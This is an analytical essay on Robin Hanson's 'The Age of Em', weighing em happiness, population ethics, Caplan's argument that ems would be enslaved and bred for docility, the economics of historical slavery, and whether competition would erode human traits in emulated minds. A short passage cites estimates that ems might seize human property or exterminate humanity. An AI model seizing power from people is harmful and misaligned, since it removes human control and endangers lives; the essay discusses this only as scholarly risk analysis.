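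Reports of happiness can mislead because people have social reasons to seem happy. In *The Opposite of What Robin Says*, Caplan quotes Hanson as saying that visible happiness serves partly to convince our associates that we care about their approval and contact. An em who will spend a century with the same nine colleagues has a strong reason to reassure them. Hanson expects teammates to be able to read the surface of one another's minds, which would make a good mood harder to fake within the team. But he also expects ems to use software to hide their feelings from outsiders, and whoever surveyed them would presumably be an outsider.

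Spurs create a bigger gap between what ems say and what they feel. Hanson's plumber remembers two hours of work a day, although he and his copies spend 2,000 of their 2,022 hours plumbing. Suppose plumbing feels like a 4 out of 10, the average in the call centres, and everything else feels like an 8. The average over the day he remembers is

(2 × 4 + 22 × 8) / 24 ≈ 7.7

and the average over all the hours that he and his copies live through is

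(2,000 × 4 + 22 × 8) / 2,022 ≈ 4.0

The plumber could therefore honestly say he has a wonderful life, although nearly all the experience in it is rather unpleasant. This is probably too pessimistic about the work, because each spur starts out rested and works for only two hours, and even a dull job is more bearable at the start of the day than at the end. But we can't learn how happy the em world is just by asking the ems who are still around to remember it.

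The same gap weakens the argument from prior agreement. Someone who agrees to a night shift finds out what it's like and can refuse the next one. The plumber remembers the two hours of plumbing, since one copy continues each day, but he never finds out what the last few minutes are like for the other 999. If those minutes are frightening, he will keep agreeing to them every morning, and each spur will remember having agreed. He could learn more by asking his spurs to send a message before they end, and a clan that cared about its members would presumably collect such messages.

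Agreement is better evidence of happiness when ems are copied for a whole career. Their clan can tell them how thousands of earlier copies felt about the same job after ten or fifty years, so they would know more about what they were agreeing to than any human who has taken a job. They might also be grateful, though gratitude doesn't always last, and a person who was very glad to get into medical school can still hate being a doctor.

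### Is a world of ems a good one?

Hanson says in the book's chapter summaries that people usually judge distant futures by how warm and moral their inhabitants are, and that the em world does well by this standard. He thinks it also does well by the utilitarian standard of how many creatures find their lives worth living, because there would be so many ems and because productive people are happier.

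Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate futures from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise. Hanson (Econlib, 2016) gave 2 to humans carrying on without any AI until they go extinct naturally, 5 to reaching the em stage, and 4.9 to reaching it and having biological humans go extinct a year later. He stressed that he was an expert on facts, not values. He gave the 5 partly for the decent chance that civilisation would continue beyond ems, so it is not a rating of em life itself.

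Philosophers disagree about how to count lives that would not otherwise exist. On the total view, a world is better if the sum of everyone's well-being is higher, while on the average view, it is better if the average person's well-being is higher. Let 1 be the well-being of a typical human now and 0 that of a life on the border of being worth living. The table shows what happens when a trillion ems join 8 billion humans.

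| World | Total well-being | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 8 billion | 1 |
| With ems at 0.5 | 508 billion | 0.50 |
| With ems at 0.01 | 18 billion | 0.02 |
| With ems at −0.01 | −2 billion | −0.002 |

If ems' lives are half as good as ours, which is the lowest figure Hanson usually gives for workaholics, the em world is more than sixty times better than a world of humans alone on the total view, but half as good on the average view. If ems were happier than humans, both views would favour the em world.

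The third row is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, a huge number of lives that are barely worth living is better than a much smaller number of very good ones. Many people take this as a reason to reject the total view. Those who accept it should still worry about how close the third row is to the fourth. If ems' lives are near the line between worth living and not worth living, a small mistake about how they feel could mean that what seemed the best outcome is actually the worst.

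Speed raises the stakes. A kilo-em lives a thousand subjective years in each clock year, so a total of happiness or misery that counts subjective time would count each of those clock years a thousand times.

With spurs, the average per person depends heavily on whether we count each copy as a separate person. The plumber makes more than seven million copies in twenty years. If each is a separate person, nearly everyone in his clan lives for two hours and spends them plumbing, so the average life is very short and probably not very good. If they are all parts of one person's life, that person has done a great deal of plumbing. The total is the same either way, provided we get it by adding up how good each hour is.

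Some philosophers think that creating happy people doesn't make the world better, but creating miserable people makes it worse. On this view, a trillion happy ems would add no value, but if 1 per cent of them were miserable instead, the em world would be very bad, because it would contain 10 billion miserable ems, more than all the humans alive today.

A supporter of the total view might welcome ems and also want to spend more on them. Bayesian Investor noticed that Hanson seems to say ems deserve charity because they are poor, which sounds wrong if most of them are comfortable. The reviewer thought Hanson might have a better argument, that charity could increase the number of happy ems more cheaply than it could help poor humans now. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses a more general version of this problem, in which mass-produced digital minds could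 benefit so much from resources that they would have a stronger claim to those resources than humans.

### How much should their contentment count?

Hanson asks readers who dislike the em world to look at it from its inhabitants' point of view before rejecting it. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he compares such readers to parents thinking of disowning a child, who he says should first find out what the child enjoys and is proud of.

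This is good advice for someone who objects to ems' values, such as their lack of interest in travel, but it is less helpful to someone who fears that ems will have bad lives. Caplan's objection on Econlib is also about a parent, but one who isn't thinking of disowning a child. Hanson had written that near-subsistence wages are historically normal, and Caplan replied that a middle-class American wouldn't feel better about a child's future poverty on hearing that most animals had been poor too.

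Asking the ems might not reassure the parent much either, because employers and lenders would have favoured people who are content on low wages. If nine in ten ordinary people would be content in good conditions and two in ten in bad ones, and you think a place is equally likely to have either, meeting a contented resident should make you 82 per cent confident that conditions there are good. But if selection has produced people of whom 99 in 100 would be content in good conditions and 95 in 100 in bad ones, meeting a contented resident should raise your confidence only from 50 per cent to 51.

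If ems feel happy, it may not matter that we would be unhappy in their place. Someone who loves cold water isn't wrong to enjoy a January swim that others would hate. If well-being consists of feeling good, selecting ems who feel good makes the world better, whatever their conditions. The objection to those conditions is stronger for people who think a good life also needs freedom or time with one's children, since an em could have little of either without minding. It is also stronger if selection mostly favours ems who say they are content, or who tolerate their conditions, rather than ems who feel happy.

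What ems do when they are free to quit would be better evidence of their happiness than what they say. Bostrom thinks it would be desirable for emulations to be able to choose oblivion if their lives became permanently worse than not existing. Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide, and they could also retire very cheaply to a slow speed. Humans may stay alive in terrible conditions because they fear death. Ems would fear ending much less, so an em's decision to keep going when it could stop at any time would be stronger evidence that its life was worth living than a human's would be. The evidence would be weaker if the em owed money, or if stopping would let down colleagues it had worked with for decades.

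## Would employers choose docile or enslaved ems instead?

Being able to quit gives an em some protection against a miserable working life, but Caplan doubts that most ems would have that option. In 2016 he argued that humans would copy the most obedient people they could find and own the copies, which would make most of Hanson's picture of em society wrong.

Caplan gives the argument in five steps:

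1. Most people would not think of ems as human, so the law would not protect them.
2. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and how the copies live. With no moral or legal barriers they would do whatever paid best, and slavery would be one of the options.
3. The only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know how much each one can do.
4. Copying removes this ignorance. An owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and then threaten every later copy with horrible pain if it does worse.
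5. Human control would last, because ems bred for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to rebel, and kindness would cost more as their numbers grew.

In this argument, workers are protected when owners can't tell what they are capable of, because harsh quotas then backfire. Caplan points out that an owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90 per cent of them, so owners do better to offer some rewards.

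Caplan says on Econlib that docile slaves, who readily submit to orders without complaint or goals of their own, are more profitable because their owners don't have to torture or scare them into compliance. He says this is why owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". Employers would therefore look for the most "robot-like" humans to emulate. Caplan doesn't find this future bleak, because he doubts that ems would be conscious. If he is right, they would feel no pain.

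Terror and docility are partly alternative ways to get ems to work hard. An owner doesn't need to frighten an em who would do anything for him, and an em who works hard to avoid pain still has wants of its own. Caplan could therefore be right that most ems would be slaves but wrong that they would have little personality, or the reverse.

### Would people think of ems as human?

Caplan expects humans to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and about as well as they treat video game characters. He offers little evidence beyond episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as people learn that someone is a machine inside. A commenter replied with a story about a man who felt terrible guilt for hurting a household robot. When Hanson proposed a bet related to the philosophy of mind, Caplan answered on Econlib (2017) that even if people said in a survey that ems were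 as human as anyone, their answers probably wouldn't predict much about their behavior. A reader thought the survey would more likely err in the other direction, because people might call ems mere programs until they had talked to one.

Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned think of ems as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody kills them against their will. But he says that if slavery were legal and a single productive em were enslaved, copies of that em could fill all the jobs for slaves.

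Speed also makes human control difficult. A kilo-em lives almost three years during each human day, so an owner who checks on his workers every morning would be like a shipowner whose crew is away on a long voyage. Peter McCluskey made this comparison in a comment under Caplan's post, and doubted that slavery had usually worked well in such conditions. Owners would have to rely on em managers, and he expected these managers to feel for their workers as human managers do for theirs.

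Owners might get around this by choosing callous managers. Caplan says plantation overseers were harsh even though they saw field slaves every day, because owners hired overseers who lacked sympathy. An em owner would need to find only one suitable overseer and could then make as many copies as he liked. But he would be trusting these overseers with his whole business for what felt to them like years at a time, and a manager with no sympathy for ems may not have much for a distant human.

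### How owners used slaves

Caplan told Hanson to read the literature on the economics of slavery, so Hanson summarised some of it in *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights. Somebody else owns all three of a slave's rights, but the owner can still choose how much to leave to the slave, and Hanson describes four such arrangements.

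| Arrangement | How it works | Where owners used it |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner directs nearly everything and often threatens pain | Galley rowing, silver mining, cotton picking, simple fighting at the front |
| Mixed control | The slave decides many details, keeps some income or status, and rarely suffers pain | Domestic service, complex jobs, and slaves who could easily escape or do damage |
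| Debt | The slave owes a fixed sum, a share of income or both, and otherwise chooses a job and a home | Cities in the southern United States |
| Ransom | The slave or the slave's associates buy the rights back, often on credit | Cases where someone else could motivate and watch the slave better |

Full control of slaves suits work that is simple and easy to check. An enslaved cook could ruin dinner in ways that were hard to prove, and an enslaved artisan could do dull work, so owners gave them reasons to work well. Hanson expects em jobs to be even more complex than ours, with more scope for sabotage, so full control would be efficient in only a few of them. Mixed control or debt would suit most of the others, and employers can make much the same arrangements with free workers. An em who borrowed to buy its own hardware, for example, would already be in debt.

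Hanson also argues that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong. One reason he gives is that owners in most periods did not raise slaves from birth, because interest rates were too high for an investment that took fifteen years to pay off. They captured adults in war instead, and the number of slaves usually fell until the next war. This makes the historical record less reassuring about ems, because copying an em takes very little time and high interest rates would not protect them.

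The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, found several errors in Robin Hanson's summary of slavery. Robin Hanson had written that slaves made up about 10 per cent of the population in the American South. Bradley Hansen put the share at 57 per cent in South Carolina and at least 25 per cent elsewhere, with Tennessee the lowest. The 1860 census supports him for the states that joined the Confederacy, where about 39 per cent of people were slaves, though the share was smaller in border states such as Missouri. In the eighteenth-century Caribbean, slaves made up around nine-tenths of the population in Jamaica and Saint-Domingue. Robin Hanson says that no ancient society came close to enslaving everybody. Some modern societies, however, came fairly close when one simple, profitable crop dominated the economy.

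Hanson also suggested that badly functioning credit markets might have kept slaves from borrowing to buy their freedom. Bradley Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a bank that lends to planters won't necessarily lend to their slaves. Slaves generally could not make enforceable contracts, and many states made it hard for owners to free them. Ems could likewise be unable to buy their freedom even in a world with well-developed credit markets.

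The other two corrections matter less for ems. Hanson nearly equated indentured servitude with slavery, which historians don't do. His claim that white men fathered only 1 or 2 per cent of slave babies was too confident, since as many as 10 per cent of former slaves told African-American interviewers that their father was white. Genetic studies also suggest that his figure is too low. African Americans have on average roughly a fifth to a quarter European ancestry, most of it through men, which would be hard to reach at 1 or 2 per cent of births in each generation.

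Hanson later changed his mind about why owners used so much pain. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, he describes a collection of advice that American slave owners wrote for one another in the mid-1800s. The owners tended to demand similar work from all slaves of the same age, sex and health, even if some could do more. They seem to have used threats mostly to enforce rules about things like bedtimes, clothes, visits, marriage and church. Competition should reduce such rules if they wasted money and mainly served to show who was in charge, but spread them if they made people work better. The advice doesn't show which is true, since the owners were describing how they thought a plantation ought to run and had every reason to think their own rules useful.

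### Does fear make people work better?

Hanson first replied to Caplan on Overcoming Bias that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work. He added that nobody uses pain to motivate the few hundred most productive people in the world. When he asked who thinks torture would make such people more productive in the long run, Caplan replied, "If they're not free to quit, I think exactly that."

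Caplan has a point that we can't infer from the absence of torture in offices whether it would work on people who couldn't leave, since programmers would quit an office that tortured them. But slaves couldn't leave either, and owners still used less pain on those with skilled jobs. Caplan thinks this was because owners were fond of the domestic slaves they saw every day and didn't know how much an artisan could produce. Hanson says in *My Caplan Turing Test* that these slaves would not have earned their owners much more if treated more harshly.

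In 1984 the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea proposed an explanation that would support Hanson. He argued that threats make people work harder but also make them anxious and resentful, which spoils work that requires care. Threats might therefore get a ditch dug faster but a gemstone cut badly. If Fenoaltea is right, owners who knew exactly what a jeweller could do would still have reason to treat him well.

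Even for simple work, it is hard to tell how much fear raises output. Econlib quotes a slave who had just begun picking cotton and dreaded the lash if he fell behind the other young men. He picked 46 pounds on his second day and 52 on his third. Fear may well have made him faster, but so would practice. Scholars also disagree about why the amount a slave picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. The historian Edward Baptist attributed the increase to quotas and whipping, while the economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attributed it mainly to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. Owners had used whips all along, so better plants seem the more likely cause of most of the increase.

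Coercion probably did raise output by making people accept work that free farmers avoided. Hanson's *Self-Control Is Slavery* observes that factory-like methods could have made farms much more productive for centuries, but farms adopted them only under slavery. Econlib's *Jeff Hummel on the Wealth of Slaves and Slave Owners* says economic historians now agree that slavery slightly increased the output of cotton and other products, though it could still have made people worse off overall. This gain would be smaller among ems, because employers could copy people who willingly work long, regular hours.

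#### Stalin's physicists

Caplan's main example of fear motivating creative people is the Soviet atomic bomb project. He says Stalin's top scientists worked under threat of death, could not flee, and reached their goal quickly.

The Soviet crash programme began in August 1945 under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's security apparatus, and tested a bomb only four years later in a country that war had devastated. But the American programme took only about three years, from the army's takeover in 1942 to the first test in 1945. Its scientists could resign without risking execution, and they had no finished design to follow, while Soviet spies had supplied a detailed description of the American bomb. The American programme shows that scientists can work extremely hard on a bomb without fear of execution. It doesn't show that fear slowed the Soviet scientists down, because the Americans had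 far more money and industry.

The Soviet scientists had other reasons to work hard. The state offered them money, cars, country houses and honours, and the historian David Holloway found that many thought their country needed its own bomb. So the best-known case of terror as a motivator looks like Hanson's mixed control, with large rewards as well as threats.

Soviet prisons provide a cleaner test. Andrei Tupolev, one of the country's leading aircraft designers, led the design of the Tu-2 bomber while imprisoned in a special design bureau, so people can evidently do excellent engineering when they can't quit. But he and his colleagues lived much better than prisoners in ordinary camps and could hope for release, which means the authorities didn't rely on fear alone.

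Caplan attributes the low productivity of ordinary camps to their main aim, which he says was to crush hated enemies. That may fit many of the Nazi camps, but it is too simple for the Soviet ones, which had production targets. Soviet camp managers at various times gave productive prisoners more food, shorter sentences and eventually wages. Squeamishness did little to restrain these managers, but they added rewards because threats weren't getting enough work done.

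Caplan can still reply that camp managers didn't know what each prisoner could do, whereas an em's owner would. This is a good argument when the job is a repeated one. If a thousand earlier copies of John fitted the same valve in twelve minutes, John has no excuse for taking twenty. But if an em is designing a new kind of valve, nobody knows how long it should take. An owner could set a dozen copies to work on the same design and compare them, but this would cost twelve times as much and be worth doing only if he could reuse the result many times.

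Terror therefore seems most useful for spurs who repeat a task that others have already done. Conventional software also does best at such tasks, and a commenter on Econlib (2016) asked why anyone would emulate a brain for such a job when they could write a program with no feelings. Jobs that still needed a human mind would tend to be those where threats work worst.

### What would an owner gain?

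Slavery can be profitable for an owner even if it makes workers less productive. Suppose a day's hardware costs 100. A free em makes goods worth 110 and, because employers compete for her, is paid all of it. An enslaved em makes goods worth 105 and needs 2 worth of supervision. Someone who hires the free em makes no profit, while the owner of the slave keeps

105 − 100 − 2 = 3

Caplan is right that an owner can profit by taking away a worker's ability to quit. But if free ems are also allowed to rent hardware, they would get it, because they can offer up to 110 and the slave's owner can offer at most 103. The owner could outbid them only if threats raised the slave's output above 112.

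If the law barred ems from being free, no free em could outbid the owner, but he would still have to decide how to treat his slave. If she made 110 when he left her alone and let her keep 4, he would be left with 6, twice what he gets through threats. Legal slavery would make most ems slaves, as Caplan says, but it wouldn't by itself lead owners to use terror.

Employers would gain little from enslaving ems because em wages would already be low. A commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that if ems earn 0.1 per cent above subsistence, supervision that costs 0.1 per cent of an em's upkeep uses up the entire gain from owning it. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that landowners want serfs or slaves when labour is scarce and free workers can demand high pay, but labour would be extremely plentiful in an em economy.

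Slavery would be most profitable early on, before competition had pushed wages down. An owner could take up to three-quarters of the pay of an em earning four times its subsistence cost. But the laws would probably still resemble ours then, and many originals would still have living friends and relatives to object. By the time attitudes had changed enough to permit slavery, it might no longer be very profitable. The danger is that early owners would write laws permitting slavery that lasted after the profits had gone.

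The same commenter noticed that copying could make it very cheap to keep ems afraid. An owner could raise one em in a brutally punishing environment, copy it a million times, and only pretend that he would punish the copies. The cost per worker would be close to zero, so supervision costs may not protect ems as well as the example suggests. The outcome would then depend on output. If terrified ems did even 3 per cent less work than contented ones, the contented ones would replace them.

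### How docile would ems be?

An employer could get docile workers without enslaving anyone, by copying a person who likes taking orders, paying her the usual wage and letting her leave whenever she wanted. A docile worker might save a human firm money by never asking for a raise, but this would save little among ems, since nearly all of them already work for close to the minimum. Her main advantage would be needing less managing.

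According to Hanson's review, researchers who fit docility into the Big Five personality traits group it with "submissive", "dependent" and "pliant" under passivity. Passive people tend to be more neurotic and more agreeable than average, and less open to new ideas. The link with neuroticism is the strongest. Of these three tendencies, only agreeableness suggests that docile people would be more productive in most jobs.

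As a rough illustration, suppose passivity correlates at 0.4 with neuroticism, 0.2 with agreeableness and −0.2 with openness. If the three traits were independent and passivity had no effect of its own, Zell and Lesick's figures for those traits would give it a correlation with performance of

0.4 × (−0.15) + 0.2 × 0.10 + (−0.2) × 0.13 ≈ −0.07

Copying the 1,000 most productive people would then make ems slightly less docile than humans, by about a third of a standard deviation, whereas Caplan predicts they would be more docile.

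This doesn't refute him, because his ideal slave is calm, tireless and content to serve, not quite the timid, dependent person psychologists call passive. His ideal slaves may be rare, but an employer choosing from billions needs very few.

Hanson found no data on docility in slave prices, but buyers probably did care about obedience. They paid more for a slave whose seller guaranteed that he would not run away. They paid less for one whose owner had sold him by choice rather than necessity, which makes sense if owners tended to get rid of troublemakers. Buyers also paid extra for artisan skills, so they didn't want obedience alone.

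Insisting on docility would leave an employer with fewer talented people to choose from. If docility is unrelated to ability and he considers only the more docile half of 10 billion people, his best candidate would on average be about 2.5 per cent less productive than the best person overall, on Hanson's productivity curve. If he considers only the most docile 2 per cent, the loss would be about 14 per cent. A docile worker would be worth copying only if the savings on management at least matched the lost productivity. Mild docility might easily meet that test, but the extreme docility that Caplan describes would be expensive unless engineers learned to alter brains to produce it.

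Docile workers can also fail to mention that something is wrong. A commenter on Econlib once employed a man on work release from prison, who could not safely disagree with him because a complaint would have sent the man back to a cell. The man did better work later, as a free employee. This is only one case, and he may have kept quiet more from fear than from temperament. But a million copies of an em who never contradicts its manager will all carry out a bad plan as faithfully as a good one.

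Hanson asked Caplan to name workers who were both highly productive and robot-like. The Soviet physicists don't support Caplan's case. Pyotr Kapitsa left the bomb project after complaining to Stalin about Beria, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became the country's most famous dissident. At best, they are evidence that an owner can get brilliant work from people who are not docile.

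Humans might still want docile ems for their own safety. Caplan thought docile ems would pose no serious threat, but in his original review on Bet On It he put the chance that Hanson's ems would seize humans' property at around 40 per cent a year, assuming a 0.5 per cent chance in each em generation. In October 2016 he and Hanson debated at the Soho Forum in New York whether robots would "eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages". Caplan reports on Econlib (2016) that Hanson gave a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation, though Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30.

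A government that took these numbers seriously might well accept 14 per cent less output in return for workers who would never rebel. It would have to persuade other governments to do the same, because a country that copied its most productive people regardless of temperament could soon have a larger economy and a stronger army.

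## How human would em minds remain under competition?

An employer who can't find a suitable worker to copy might try to make one by altering an em's brain. Hanson expects these changes to stay small, while Alexander expects them to continue until an em thinks only about its work.

### Why Hanson expects familiar minds

Hanson thinks complex brains are like old programs, in which a change in one place can break something that seems unrelated. According to the book's chapter summaries, ems are therefore unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. They are more likely to lose some of their inclinations, such as those towards art, sex or parenting.

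A capacity is something a mind can do, and an inclination is how much it wants to do it. An em probably enjoys music using the same hearing, memory and sense of timing that it uses to follow a conversation, so removing its capacity for music might leave it unable to follow instructions. Making it indifferent to music could take a much smaller change. Some people already get no pleasure from music, although they hear it normally and enjoy other things, and many antidepressants reduce people's interest in sex without making them worse at tasks such as accounting.

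Hanson expects human features to last longest if they support social interaction, serve as shared standards, or occur in most mammals. He calls these the most entrenched, presumably because changing them would disrupt much else. If one clan stopped smiling when pleased, its members would confuse the people they worked with. On this reasoning, ems might give up painting long before they gave up gossip. A more efficient language would be no use to a clan whose customers all spoke the old one. Sleep, fear and attachment to companions are far older than speech, so newer parts of the brain evolved to work with them.

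*Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, includes a disagreement about how tangled the brain is. One side compares the brain to legacy software, which programmers try to clean up with very limited success. The other side points out that a brain-machine interface with a few hundred electrodes can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord, so engineers can separate some parts of the brain without mapping every cell. But nobody has bypassed the parts that judge a legal argument, and moving a limb may be an unusually easy case because anyone can see whether the arm went where its owner wanted.

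Engineers could also delete parts of an em's brain without understanding them. In 2014 Chinese doctors described a woman of 24 who was born without a cerebellum, which normally holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech slightly, but she was married and had a daughter. An em at a virtual desk might manage with even less control of movement. Adults who lose their cerebellum usually do worse than she did, because their brains developed to rely on it, but firms could experiment on young trainees.

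A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that making em minds more efficient might be very profitable, since any company would prefer an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power. That em would be 11 per cent more productive per unit of processing power, whereas Hanson expects the best clan in a job to lead by only about 3 per cent. The commenter added that researchers could license their improved em for 5 per cent of its wages and so collect 5 per cent of a whole industry's pay. Hanson allows that ems may expand or shrink particular brain regions. Shrinking the cerebellum, at least, would probably change how John moves more than what he cares about.

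In *Embracing competitive developments*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene gives reasons to expect em minds both to stay human and to change. He suggests that human intelligence may depend on a balance so fine that most modifications would endanger survival. A mind that could rewrite its own rewards might lose any reason to act. But he also thinks emulation would give researchers access to every operation in the brain, so they could make gradual changes and check that the mind still wanted to survive. If he is right about both, the first ems would be very much like us, but later ones might differ.

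### Alexander's worker with one thought

Alexander begins his objection, in his *Book review* of *The Age of Em*, by saying that a high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant already available, can greatly reduce sexual desire. Ems don't need sex to reproduce, and it takes up time and attention. Hanson himself thinks that many of the most productive ems might accept a tweak with effects like castration. Alexander expects this to happen almost as soon as the first ems arrive.

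Stimulants would come next. Adderall helps people concentrate, but it is addictive and can damage their health. An em has no body to damage, engineers could apply the effect to one small region of its brain, and an employer could replace an em who reacted badly with a backup. Brain research would also speed up, because scientists could open a brain without killing anyone and run randomised trials on thousands of identical copies. An employer might even control an em's reward centre, the circuits that make things feel good, to make it love whatever task it was given.

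Each of these changes would be profitable, so rival firms would have to copy them. If an em drafting contracts began to wonder about philosophy, its employer would increase the dose. Alexander thinks this ends with workers who have no thoughts beyond their current task and don't want any. He sees almost no interesting difference between such a world and one without people, where algorithms run the mines, factories and banks and trade only with one another. He isn't sure what it would mean for these ems to be conscious.

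History gives some support to his claim about sex. Byzantine and Chinese emperors gave eunuchs some of their most demanding jobs. Narses completed the reconquest of Italy for Justinian, and Zheng He commanded the great Ming fleets. But eunuchs at court also formed factions, made fortunes and adopted sons. People can evidently lose much of their sex drive, do excellent work, and still care about a great deal besides their duties.

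### Do breaks, daydreams and love earn their keep?

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Alexander has too little respect for the functions of human behaviour. Our habits and mental modules exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thinks it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start again. He says that breaks make even motivated workers more productive, and that a wandering mind can find hidden problems and opportunities. He also says that workers who only do their immediate tasks often lose out to those who attend to relationships and office politics, and that love and sex help people form relationships. He makes no promises about the long term, but he can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era.

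Hanson cited no studies for this, and the research on breaks is less favourable than he suggests. Albulescu and colleagues (2022) pooled experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes. The breaks made people less tired and more energetic, but the average effect on performance was small and not clearly different from zero. Longer breaks helped more. Dababneh and colleagues (2001) gave workers in a meat-processing plant an extra 36 minutes of breaks a day and found that production didn't fall. That is good for the workers, but an employer who cared only about output would have no reason to prefer either schedule.

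Copying makes breaks less useful still. On the fatigue figures Hanson cites, an em who works for an hour averages 97 per cent of its best performance and then needs six minutes to recover. Its output per minute of hardware, as a share of its best, is

0.97 × 60/66 ≈ 0.88

A one-hour spur needs no recovery, so it gets the full 0.97, or 10 per cent more. Hanson is right that breaks are part of being productive, but in the economy he describes, most of the copies who benefit from a break would be made after it and would only remember taking it.

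The value of a wandering mind depends on the job. A meta-analysis of 88 samples by Randall, Oswald and Beier (2014) found that people whose minds wander more do worse at the task at hand. The best-known evidence for a benefit comes from Baird and colleagues (2012), who asked 145 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Those who then did an easy task that let their minds wander improved most when they returned to the same objects. But three later studies by Smeekens and Kane (2016) found that how much people's minds wandered during the intervening task did not predict how creative they were afterwards.

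Gable and colleagues (2019) had professional writers and physicists report their most important idea each day. About a fifth of these ideas came while the person was neither working nor thinking about the problem. This suggests that a firm would be unwise to stop its physicists from daydreaming, though it doesn't prove that daydreaming is better than working, since people spend many hours a day away from their desks and some ideas will come then. A spur that spends its one hour checking a contract has much less to gain from daydreaming.

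Existing stimulants also work less well than Alexander's argument requires. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy people three smart drugs and a placebo on different occasions, then asked them to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations, but the quality of their effort fell. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. Ems would be copies of people who already do extremely well without drugs. Still, Alexander imagines tweaks far more precise than a pill, and this experiment doesn't show how well those would work.

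Hanson's point about office politics is the weakest part of his reply. If Mary gets promoted for flattering her boss, the flattery has helped her but not necessarily the firm, and em firms would choose whole teams by what they produce. Affection between colleagues is easier to defend, at least in teams that stay together for whole careers.

So employers would have strong reasons to narrow the attention of spurs, who do most of the work, and weaker reasons to change the ems they are copied from. Hanson suggests that ems might be able to switch their sexuality off and on. With a similar switch for attention, John could have a wide-ranging mind in the evening and send out a thousand single-minded copies to work as plumbers in the morning. Alexander would then be right about most of the copies at any moment, although an outsider who met John after work might think Hanson was right.

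### A thousand small changes

Alexander's argument doesn't need any single tweak to have a dramatic effect. Hanson's own forecast of low wages assumes 1,000 useful tweaks. If each one increases output by 0.1 per cent and the gains multiply, then together they multiply output by

1.001^1000 ≈ 2.7

A clan that refused all the tweaks would make 1 unit with the same hardware that its rivals used to make 2.7. Competition would lower the price until the clan earned only about 37 per cent of what it needed to exist. Refusing even thirty tweaks could be fatal, since together they add 3 per cent to output, enough to cancel the best clan's usual lead. A clan whose wages were 10 per cent above subsistence could refuse about 95 before its wages fell to subsistence.

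John might never face a change that seemed worth resisting. He might agree to care slightly less about football, and later about his garden. He would judge each new change using the tastes that the previous one left him with.

The gains probably wouldn't multiply like this, though. If John loses 10 per cent of his working time to distraction, tweaks that reduce distraction can't raise his output by more than about 11 per cent in total, however many there are. To multiply his output by 2.7, engineers would have to improve many different things, such as memory, reasoning and hardware efficiency. Many of those improvements wouldn't change John's interests, so a clan could become much more productive without becoming much less human.

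Tweaks could also interfere with one another. A thousand tweaks make 499,500 pairs, and if only one pair in 10,000 clashed, there would still be about 50 clashes to find and fix. Hanson expects this kind of difficulty in a complex brain.

### Would there be time to find them?

The short length of the em era would not protect human traits, because ems would do the research needed to change them. A kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, lives twenty years in about a week, so researchers could run 100 consecutive twenty-year trials in two calendar years.

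Ems could also measure very small benefits from mental tweaks. Suppose the output of John's copies varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. To reliably detect a tweak that raises output by 0.1 per cent, researchers would need about 40,000 copies with the tweak and 40,000 without it, each working for one day. That is about 219 subjective years of work, but a clan with a billion members does over ten thousand times as much every subjective day.

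Harms would be harder to find. A tweak might make John a little less willing to admit mistakes, and nobody would notice until a crisis that comes once in twenty years. Researchers would have to follow many copies through whole careers in realistic jobs, and they might not think to test the situation where the problem appears.

A spur doesn't live long enough for most of the harm from mental tweaks to matter. If a tweak ruins John's judgement within a month, an employer can still use it in a copy that lasts an hour, just as the employer has no commercial reason to worry about addiction when giving that copy a stimulant. The difficulty of finding harmless tweaks therefore protects long-lived ems much more than it protects spurs.

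In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson argues that human-like minds would last through more doublings of the economy if ems came first than if ordinary software replaced human workers directly. He doesn't claim that they would last forever. He says ems would look for useful ways to take emulations apart and modify them, and would be better at this than humans would have been without ems. He compares the situation to that of a Microsoft engineer in 1990, whose work was more likely to survive into the software of 2016 if Microsoft's systems stayed dominant. Similarly, ems would design their offices, laws and software for human-like minds, which would make those minds more expensive to replace.

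It is unclear how much this would achieve. A commenter asked what lasting influence horses have had on transport. People built roads and carriages around horses for thousands of years, then replaced the horses within a few decades once engines were good enough.

### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), written long before Hanson's book, Bostrom described two ways competition among uploads could remove most of what we value. He presents them as possibilities rather than predictions, to counter the view that evolution will keep producing better things because it has so far. That record is weak evidence, because even if life had gone badly on nearly every planet, anyone able to ask how evolution had gone would be living on one where it had gone well.

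In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, researchers learn to isolate parts of uploaded minds and connect them to parts of others. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a module that does it better. Then it rents modules for language and eventually for managing its personal life. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, as some people now prefer to grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and are outcompeted. The resulting society is rich and complicated but contains no one whose welfare matters.

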